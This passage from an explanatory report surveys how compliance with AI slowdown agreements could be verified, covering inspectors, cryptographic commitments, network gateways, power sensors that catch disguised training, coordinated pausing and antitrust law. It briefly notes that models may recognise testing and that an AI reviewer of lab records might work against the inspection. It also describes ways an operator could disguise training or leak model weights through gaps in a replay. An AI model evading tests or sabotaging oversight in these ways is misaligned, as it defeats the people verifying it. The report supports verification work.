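Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The others use features of the chips or devices attached to them. The first three rely on the fact that large groups find it hard to keep secrets. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These counts also leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers.

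The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on the size of the group. If each of 287 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. With 30 people, it is 26%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a state that cheats on purpose can lower all of them at once by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. This is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three methods unclear.

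Baker and colleagues would strengthen whistleblower programmes by letting employees see, in confidence, some of the claims their employer has made to the Verifier. Employees can report a lie only if they know what the company declared. They would also meet the Verifier's staff in person at regular intervals, so that a government could not easily cut off contact. Both measures need the Prover's cooperation. Questions to employees would stay within an agreed scope to protect trade secrets.

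Paying whistleblowers helps too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In a 2016 case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. Scher suggests adding asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more than cash to someone informing on their own government.

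Interviews can catch people who are hiding something, because members of a group that has agreed on a false story may contradict each other. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. Better lie detection would make interviews far more informative, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Scher lists it as an option but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable.

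The main advantage of relying on people is that all of this could start quickly. The approach may become less effective over time, because a secret project will need fewer people if AI systems take over most of the work of building AI. Baker and colleagues expect that some will still be needed, for instance to run the organisation and maintain the data centres.

### Inspectors inside the company

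Whole-lab inspection would combine several of these methods. In the version AI Frontiers described in August 2026, American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's leading AI companies. They could stand beside employees, question them about their work, and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to internal communications, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use, so they would see about as much as the company's own head of information security.

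The proposal relies on records that developers already keep. Companies log their experiments and the jobs that staff submit to the chips, and according to the commentary, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Giving inspectors access would then mostly require granting permissions. Nobody could read all the records, so inspectors might direct the company's AI agents, or outside agents they trusted, to search for possible violations and pass them to a human.

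With this access, inspectors could check rules that are much more specific than a cap on FLOP:

- **AI systems doing AI research.** Inspectors would look at the jobs that used the most computing and ask whether their purpose was to make models more capable. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work without supervision and how much computing a company spends on running its own models internally, and could check that no AI system starts a training run or approves a release.
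- **Post-training**, which is further training after a model's main phase. Inspectors would compare a model's abilities before and after, and read the training data to see which abilities it was meant to improve. An agreement might permit progress in medicine or in resistance to misuse while blocking a large general gain.
- **Equipment.** Inspectors could confirm that a company had converted a data centre so that it could only do inference, or that emergency switches would shut its models down.

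AI Frontiers' commentary says that inspectors could do this "without needing a single new invention". It says joint inspection could sustain a slowdown for many years, giving the two countries time to develop better tools. As a precedent, it cites the American and Soviet inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. It calls the loss of secrecy a small drawback because, in its view, the secrets already leak.

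The claim about inventions is fair for access, since a person can read a log today, but interpreting the logs is harder. A limit on gains from post-training requires reliable measurements of a model's abilities, which evaluators still lack. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If AI systems read the records, the Verifier also has to know that the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing system is competent, resists manipulation and is not working against the inspection. The comparison with warheads also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because inspectors can count warheads but have to judge the purpose of an experiment, and American and Chinese inspectors could easily disagree about that.

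Host governments would also have to agree to inspections and continue to allow them. Inspecting whole labs would be more intrusive than the missile-site inspections that the United States would not accept at home in the INF negotiations. According to the commentary, a political shock, such as mass unemployment or an AI-assisted attack, could persuade both governments to agree. The commentary also argues that if one country refused or later withdrew access, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls or sabotage. This might work as a threat, but a government that resorted to sabotage would no longer be verifying the other country's training runs.

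Even when hosts cooperate, inspectors can visit only the sites those hosts disclose. Since the leading developers probably account for under half of the world's AI compute, inspectors with full access to all of them might not see most of the chips. AI Frontiers' commentary proposes covering the rest with a chip inventory. The leading chip producers would hand over detailed production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the computing at visible projects, then use satellite images and electricity data as a precaution. The commentary describes this as straightforward because chip production is so hard to hide. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring production looks feasible, but they are less confident about chips already in circulation. They also think voluntary declarations would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.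 For known companies, whole-lab inspection looks like the strongest check available without new devices. Its value against a secret project would depend on how many chips the inventory left unaccounted for.

### Is research harder to check than a training run?

Even with limits on training runs, developers could make AI more capable by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what once took 432. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

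Such research needs far fewer chips than a large run. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, on the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Around half of these innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is 1/500,000 of the computation in the Grok 4 run, and 8 chips is below MIRI's 16-chip line. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

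Some features of research do make it easier to police. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and a legal ban would drive away most of them, along with their investors. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

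Scher's paper catalogues 28 mechanisms, and which are most promising depends on who might be breaking the rules. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most useful against secret projects. For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher favours automated review of their code and of users' requests to their AI models, with humans stepping in only when the software flags something. Organisations could also register research plans in advance, or have five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. The signed statements would cost little, but a competent adversary could arrange for false ones.

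Inspecting monitored data centres could also expose research done elsewhere. A secret group might develop a new method on a few chips, but to get the full benefit it would want to train a large model, and the large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could spot undeclared methods. The MIRI draft has a rule of this kind, which allows runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques from an approved list.

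The rule cannot cover a project with its own large data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. They would become more dangerous once AI systems could do the research, because a project would then need chips but few human experts, so whistleblowers and interviews would reveal little. But close surveillance of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of human researchers. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could use some of the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

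## What can devices check without exposing secrets?

Inspectors who only visit a data centre learn too little about what the chips are doing, but giving them access to a developer's records would reveal more than most governments would show a rival. Devices could help by examining a training run in detail and reporting to the Verifier little more than whether it matches the declaration.

Much of this work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, credit Shavit with proposing to monitor computing to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. In that proposal, chips log their own activity for later analysis. More recent designs also use separate devices, which engineers could add to chips already in service.

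### One training run, step by step

Suppose a Prover declares a 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s.

The Prover first commits to its records by means of a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file with the same string. A hash therefore works like a sealed envelope. The Prover sends the Verifier the hashes of its training code, its data in the order of use, its settings, and the copies of the model that it saves along the way. The Verifier cannot read any of these, but if the Prover later produces a different file, the hashes will not match. (The Prover should add a long random number to any short or predictable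 file before hashing it. Otherwise the Verifier could hash every likely version and see which one fits.)

Developers already save intermediate copies of the model so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. For each segment of training between two consecutive copies, the Prover claims that the stated code and data produced the second copy from the first. If the Prover saves a copy every minute, the run has about 41,700 segments.

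During the run, network taps hash the data passing along the cables and record the time. Baker and colleagues would place taps between the chips, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. The hashes tie the Prover's records to what its machines sent, which makes it much harder to invent a history afterwards.

The Verifier picks segments at random only after the Prover has committed to its records. To keep either side from steering the choice, they can use a digital coin flip, in which each commits to a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

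If a fraction f of the segments is false and the Verifier checks k of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and all k have to miss for the Prover to escape. For the run in the example, this gives:

| False share of segments (f) | Computing it represents | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
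| 0.1% | 10²³ FLOP | 1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the Verifier needs about 3 ÷ f checks to be 95% confident of catching at least one false segment, where f is the share of segments that are false. The total number of segments hardly matters, so a longer run with the same false share does not need more checks. The formula assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If it detects one only half the time, the Verifier needs about twice as many checks.

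The checks run on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have inspected and guard together. For each chosen segment, the Prover submits the starting copy, the code and the data. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the computation, and compares the result with the copy the Prover declared. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 100 minutes to repeat a segment covering one minute of training, and about three weeks to repeat 300 of them, although these amount to only 0.7% of the original computing.

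Shorter segments take less computing to check but require more storage. If each saved copy takes up 10 terabytes, saving one every minute fills more than 400 petabytes over the run. Saving one every ten minutes cuts that to about 42 petabytes, but the same 300 checks would take the trusted cluster nearly seven months. The Prover would also have to keep the files for as long as the Verifier may ask for them.

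Recomputing a segment may give a slightly different result even when both runs are honest, because chips round their results and the order in which many chips add up numbers can vary. Any difference changes the hash completely, so either the Prover has to make its computing exactly repeatable, or the trusted cluster has to compare the copies themselves rather than their hashes and accept small discrepancies. A generous tolerance could let some false results through.

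Recomputing every segment would still show only that the declared run took place. The chips might also have done other work, so the last step is compute accounting, in which sensors estimate how much work the site did and the Verifier checks whether the declared work explains all of it.

### What does the Verifier learn?

| Step | What the Verifier receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Hashes, and the times when they arrived | Code, data, settings and weights |
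| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic, with times | The content of the traffic |
| Recomputation | "Match" or "no match" for each chosen segment | Everything the Prover sent to the trusted cluster |
| Sensors | Power use, or a verdict based on it | The content of the work, if the sensor is coarse enough |

The Verifier also learns roughly when the run took place, how long it lasted and how often the Prover saved its model. It would know most of this from the declaration.

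The secrets are safe only if the trusted cluster is secure. During a check, it holds a copy of the model and part of the training data, so a leak there could be worse than one from an ordinary inspection. Both sides would have to be satisfied with its hardware, software and guards, and with everything that leaves the building. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved problem. The task is manageable in size, since two governments can examine 1,000 chips far more thoroughly than 100,000.

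A fast sensor on a Prover's power cable could be used to spy on the Prover. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models, and even to reconstruct users' text. Recording fewer samples could reduce the risk, and the study's detector worked almost as well with only one in 256 of the original samples. An agreement could limit how fast a sensor may record, or require a sealed device to analyse the recordings and release only a verdict.

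### Can a tap work if neither side trusts it?

A tap carries sensitive data, so each side has reason to suspect the other of tampering with it. The usual solution is a device that both sides have vetted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (June 2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, doubt that vetting is enough. They cite a survey of techniques for verifying chip manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design does not need a processor that both sides trust.

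The design places a gateway on every link between a computing cluster and the outside world. Data leaving the cluster passes through the following stages:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that are free to vary and could carry a hidden message. Where the new values have to be random, both sides generate them with a coin flip.
2. It holds packets briefly and sends them on at fixed times, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
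3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
4. The Verifier can later pick hashes and challenge the Prover to produce the original data. A separate secure facility replays the computation and checks whether it gives the recorded output.

Each side uses passive optical splitters to monitor the parts that the other controls. A splitter divides the light in a fibre so that both sides receive the same signal. The Prover can confirm that only correct hashes go to the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them on the way. The splitters run no software, so neither side has to trust the other's programming.

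Cankaya and colleagues write about clusters that serve a finished model to customers, so the gateway is more useful for a pause than for checking a permitted training run. If the Prover secretly swapped in a new model, a replay with the declared model would give different answers. The gateway makes the results of hidden computing hard to take out of the building, provided no other route exists, but it does not directly prevent that computing or restrict what comes in.

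The largest remaining gap comes from AI outputs that a replay cannot reproduce exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, these mismatches could hide about 40 megabits of data a second in the output of a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in under three days. Making outputs exactly repeatable would shrink the gap. Inference is already exactly repeatable on many systems when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for this that reportedly slows inference only slightly.

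So far, the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing equipment that processes traffic at such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want specialists in cyber and physical security to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

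### Does the declared work explain the power bill?

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a power meter outside the Prover's control might show how much computing took place. This is difficult because operations use different amounts of energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The number format accounted for most of this range. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying.

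The same energy reading therefore fits many different amounts of work. Let h be the declared work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, on the same scale, is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (e₁ − e₀) ÷ c + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

Here e₁ and e₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b accounts for uncertainty about a chip's idle power, and the factor g accounts for hidden work in a format that the chip handles faster. The first limit requires hidden work to fit within the Verifier's uncertainty about energy, and the second requires it to fit on the chip.

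With the measured values, the worst case for the Verifier comes when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

capacity limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

A meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs twice as fast in the other format. It is an upper bound that assumes everything favours the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% in a laboratory test, so the true worst case lies between 41% and 116%.

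The bound falls as the Verifier learns or assumes more:

| What the Verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads measured in the laboratory | 0.071 |
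| The chip was in use throughout, not cold | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work changes the bound substantially, but only if the Verifier also knows the clock speed at which the Prover's chips ran. No method for establishing the clock speed is ready to deploy, and without that information the bound stays at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, which a Verifier might not accept.

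Even the best figure, 5.9% of full capacity, would be too loose for some agreements. If it applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run could use that capacity to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 196 days, so power measurements alone could not verify an annual cap at that level. Nobody has shown that the figure applies to such a site. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s, read the energy from the chip's own counter instead of a separate meter, and did not extend the bound to many chips together.

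### Can a sensor recognise training?

A sensor can help estimate the amount of computing or identify the kind of work. The 2026 experiments had more success with the latter.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters already built into Nvidia chips, including those for power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Software trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training runs and retraining the software to detect them. This produced 20 families of disguise, and they tested the software on each family after training it only on the others. When several chips worked together, the software detected at least 99.6% of cases. It did worst when the researchers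 designed a disguise using the inner workings of an earlier version of the software, detecting between 43% and 87% of cases that were not in its training data.

The physical demands of training give us reason to expect such methods to keep working. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because the system also has to work out how to change the weights. A cheater can spread this extra work out or do less of it, but cannot train without it. The weak point is the counters, which the Prover's own software reads and could misreport. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that engineers have yet to build, which would protect the readings, sign them on their way to the Verifier and confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

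Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings lasted five seconds each and covered 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update at the end of a training step, which briefly lowers the power draw, was the easiest moment to recognise.

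Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. For three of the methods, the detector caught at least 99% of the recordings, even without prior examples of the method. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after they added a rule that looks for the weight update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would be a serious setback for a developer in a race. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that they tried only a limited set of disguises on one chip. The models had 4 to 21 billion weights, so the study doesn't show how the signal would look in a frontier run spread over thousands of chips.

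Both studies taught software to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested whether software could tell if a chip was doing its declared work. It used 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, again made with a probe on the chip's power supply. The software learned only from the declared work, which was inference and idle time, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On the test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds.

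With this approach, the Verifier does not have to anticipate every disguise. An alarm means only that the Prover has departed from its declaration, perhaps for a harmless reason. The software raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, all but about half an hour of which was idle time. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 alarms an hour.

The method depends on the quality of the first recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. When the recordings contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work. The Verifier therefore has to watch the recordings being made and occasionally test the monitor with known undeclared work. The recordings should also cover several days, since a monitor that used recordings from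 a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and one model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It did not test disguises that adapt to the detector. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing demand, and the Verifier would need recordings of every declared type of work. How fast that burden would grow is unknown.

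Putting a probe on every chip would be a major undertaking at a large site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who also ran the study of hidden computing, tested whether one power meter for the whole building could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. The team searched for the cycle using a sonar technique that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%. The meter only had to take two readings a second.

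One of the eight disguises tested defeated the method in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267% more computing. These results come from simulated power data, not from a real data centre. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

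All four methods suit a pause better than a cap. If a site may do only inference, any sign of training is a reason to investigate. If the Prover may train there up to a limit, the sensor would go off every day without showing whether the Prover had reached it.

### Chips, taps or sensors?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing and usage records and coarse monitoring of power use are at the top. Counting operations inside the chip, which would suit a cap best, is two levels lower because nobody has built a working prototype.

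Engineers have proposed three ways to count how much computing a chip does. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which permits only a set amount of computing before it needs a new licence. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another puts a single guarded processor between the chip and the outside world, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third and cheapest is to adapt the counters that chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined opponent, because manufacturers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

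| | On-chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they work with existing chips? | Partly. Insecure chips may need replacing | Some versions can. The strongest need new hardware next to the chip | Yes, but the checks probably also need a trusted cluster |
| Who has to trust the hardware? | Both sides have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer | Both sides have to trust a vetted device, or each watches the other's parts, as in the June design | The Verifier trusts its own sensor. The Prover has to accept what it records |
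| What might they establish? | Potentially the most detailed account of what a chip did | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Whether something undeclared is running, and roughly how much |
| Evidence so far | Laboratory tests with existing counters, on the assumption that nobody falsifies them | Designs and a software simulation | Laboratory tests on single chips, and simulations of a whole site |

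Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to leave the smallest margin of error eventually, but that could take a long time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop them, and another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. If the firms began in January 2027, the features would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Requiring such features is practical because a few manufacturers dominate chip production, but their dominance is likely to weaken in the meantime.

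An agreement within the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on devices outside the chip. Sensors have better test results, but taps and recomputation cover more of what inspectors need to know. Re-running declared work also makes power measurements much more informative. Ansari argues that these devices do not need to be impossible to tamper with. It may be enough that inspectors can see when someone has interfered, as with the seals on nuclear equipment.

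The experimental evidence is very new. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether software can recognise AI training when the operator is trying to hide it. By the end of November, three research groups had done so. They ran their own workloads on at most eight chips at a time or simulated a data centre, so none of the experiments was a field trial. Both studies of H200 chips used equipment from Amodo Design, which hosts chips fitted with measuring instruments for security research.

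The next step could be inexpensive. Cankaya and colleagues say a first demonstration of their design would need only one server, one gateway and one machine for replaying the work. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes with AI companies and government institutes, and for outside teams to try to defeat what the pilots produce. Until this is done, they expect a determined state could probably get around the technical checks.

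## What can developers do before any agreement binds them?

A developer can postpone a training run, and let outsiders confirm the delay, without waiting for a treaty or a tamper-proof sensor. In 2026, staff and executives at several leading developers said that the industry might have to slow down, but that no company could reasonably do so alone. Each would have to rely on its rivals to slow down too, without being able to see their records or data centres.

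Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes its title from the game in which cheating always looks better. If the developers mean what they say, their problem is easier than that. Suppose a developer values a joint slowdown at 3, racing while its rival slows at 2, a race between both at 1, and slowing alone at 0. If q is the chance that the rival slows, slowing yields 3q on average and racing yields 2q + (1 − q). Slowing is the better choice when

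q > ½.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and reliable information about the rival is enough to solve it. If racing while the rival slows were worth 4, no value of q would be high enough to make the developer slow down unless it also feared a penalty. Even an assurance game gets harder with more rivals. If a slowdown works only when all four of a developer's rivals join in, and each decides independently, the developer has to be about 84% sure of each one. Public statements cannot show which game the companies are in, because a company that intended to race would have good reason to make the same statements.

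### Pausing when a model fails a test

An early scheme for such promises came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
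3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A test result would therefore trigger the pause, rather than a date or a number of FLOP. The pause would also cover releases, access to similar models already in use, and publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model has to be to fail and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Both gaps would cause disputes, since a developer told to stop because of a competitor's model would want to argue that its own was different.

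They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who does the checking:

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who checks the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, who can claim contractual penalties | The developers together |
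| Mutual auditor | An auditor that all of them hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising. Competitors would not have to look inside one another's companies, and all of them would face the same tests. But one judgement by the auditor could cost a developer billions of dollars in revenue. If each developer hired its own auditor instead, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. The proposal is also weak on verification, because access to a model lets an auditor test that model but does not reveal a training run that the developer has not disclosed.

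In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could serve as a mutual auditor, ARC Evals, which has since become METR.

### Conditional promises in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 4 June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Its statement, *When AI builds itself*, said that a pause would require several countries to take part and a way to verify that they had.

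More than 1,200 employees of AI companies took a similar position in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but it did not ask any company to slow down yet. One policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause.

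On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first, each developer admits embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on that order, but considers the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed only to that step. Altman replied that committing to such evaluators was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

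Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's September commitment was to let others watch it, not to slow down on its own. In an assurance game, being watched can still help by raising a rival's estimate of q, but only if the rival also wants a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their own models because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

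### Would it be legal to slow down together?

Amodei's second step may conflict with competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, including those whose sole purpose is to restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. If a court put a joint slowdown in the first group, a safety justification would probably not save it.

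How companies frame an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second much more favorably, but that promise would leave each developer as unsure as before about what the others were doing. According to their analysis, training compute is one of the things Amodei suggested companies might limit. A cap on FLOP is one of the easier rules to state and check, but an agreement between private competitors to adopt one comes close to a textbook restriction of output.

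Alaga and Schuett foresaw the antitrust problem in 2023 and left it for lawyers to resolve. They guessed that developers could avoid it by each signing a separate contract with a third party. That may be too optimistic, because US courts can treat parallel contracts with one intermediary as a single conspiracy if the competitors understood that they were acting together.

Officials have mostly said that cooperation on safety is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements by current and former heads of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's antitrust division. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and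 security. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that companies want an antitrust exemption to keep out competitors. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, whereas Amodei asked for a narrow one.

These positions concern different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. In 2014 the two agencies declared that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and AI developers could probably exchange reports of dangerous behaviour in the same way. Mondaq warns that this precedent may not cover how fast companies develop AI or when they release it. Each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, but a coordinated slowdown is harder to defend legally.

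Lawyers disagree about that case. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. In Europe, carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common safety standard for AI could cause similar legal trouble if it discouraged any company from exceeding it.

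Little of this was settled by the end of November. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Two senators have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft by Chinese companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the proposal became part of an annual defence bill. The exemption would not cover an agreement on the pace of development. Developers also risk litigation. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow progress. Even favourable guidance from the agencies would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

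A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid most of these difficulties, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. Until such a law exists, the safest steps are those each developer can take separately. For verification, the most useful of these is admitting outside evaluators.

### Who are the embedded evaluators?

Developers can voluntarily give outside evaluators access to their internal systems, as Anthropic has begun to do. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture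 (their internal design). Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. It tries to share these details when the case is strong enough, after internal approval, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

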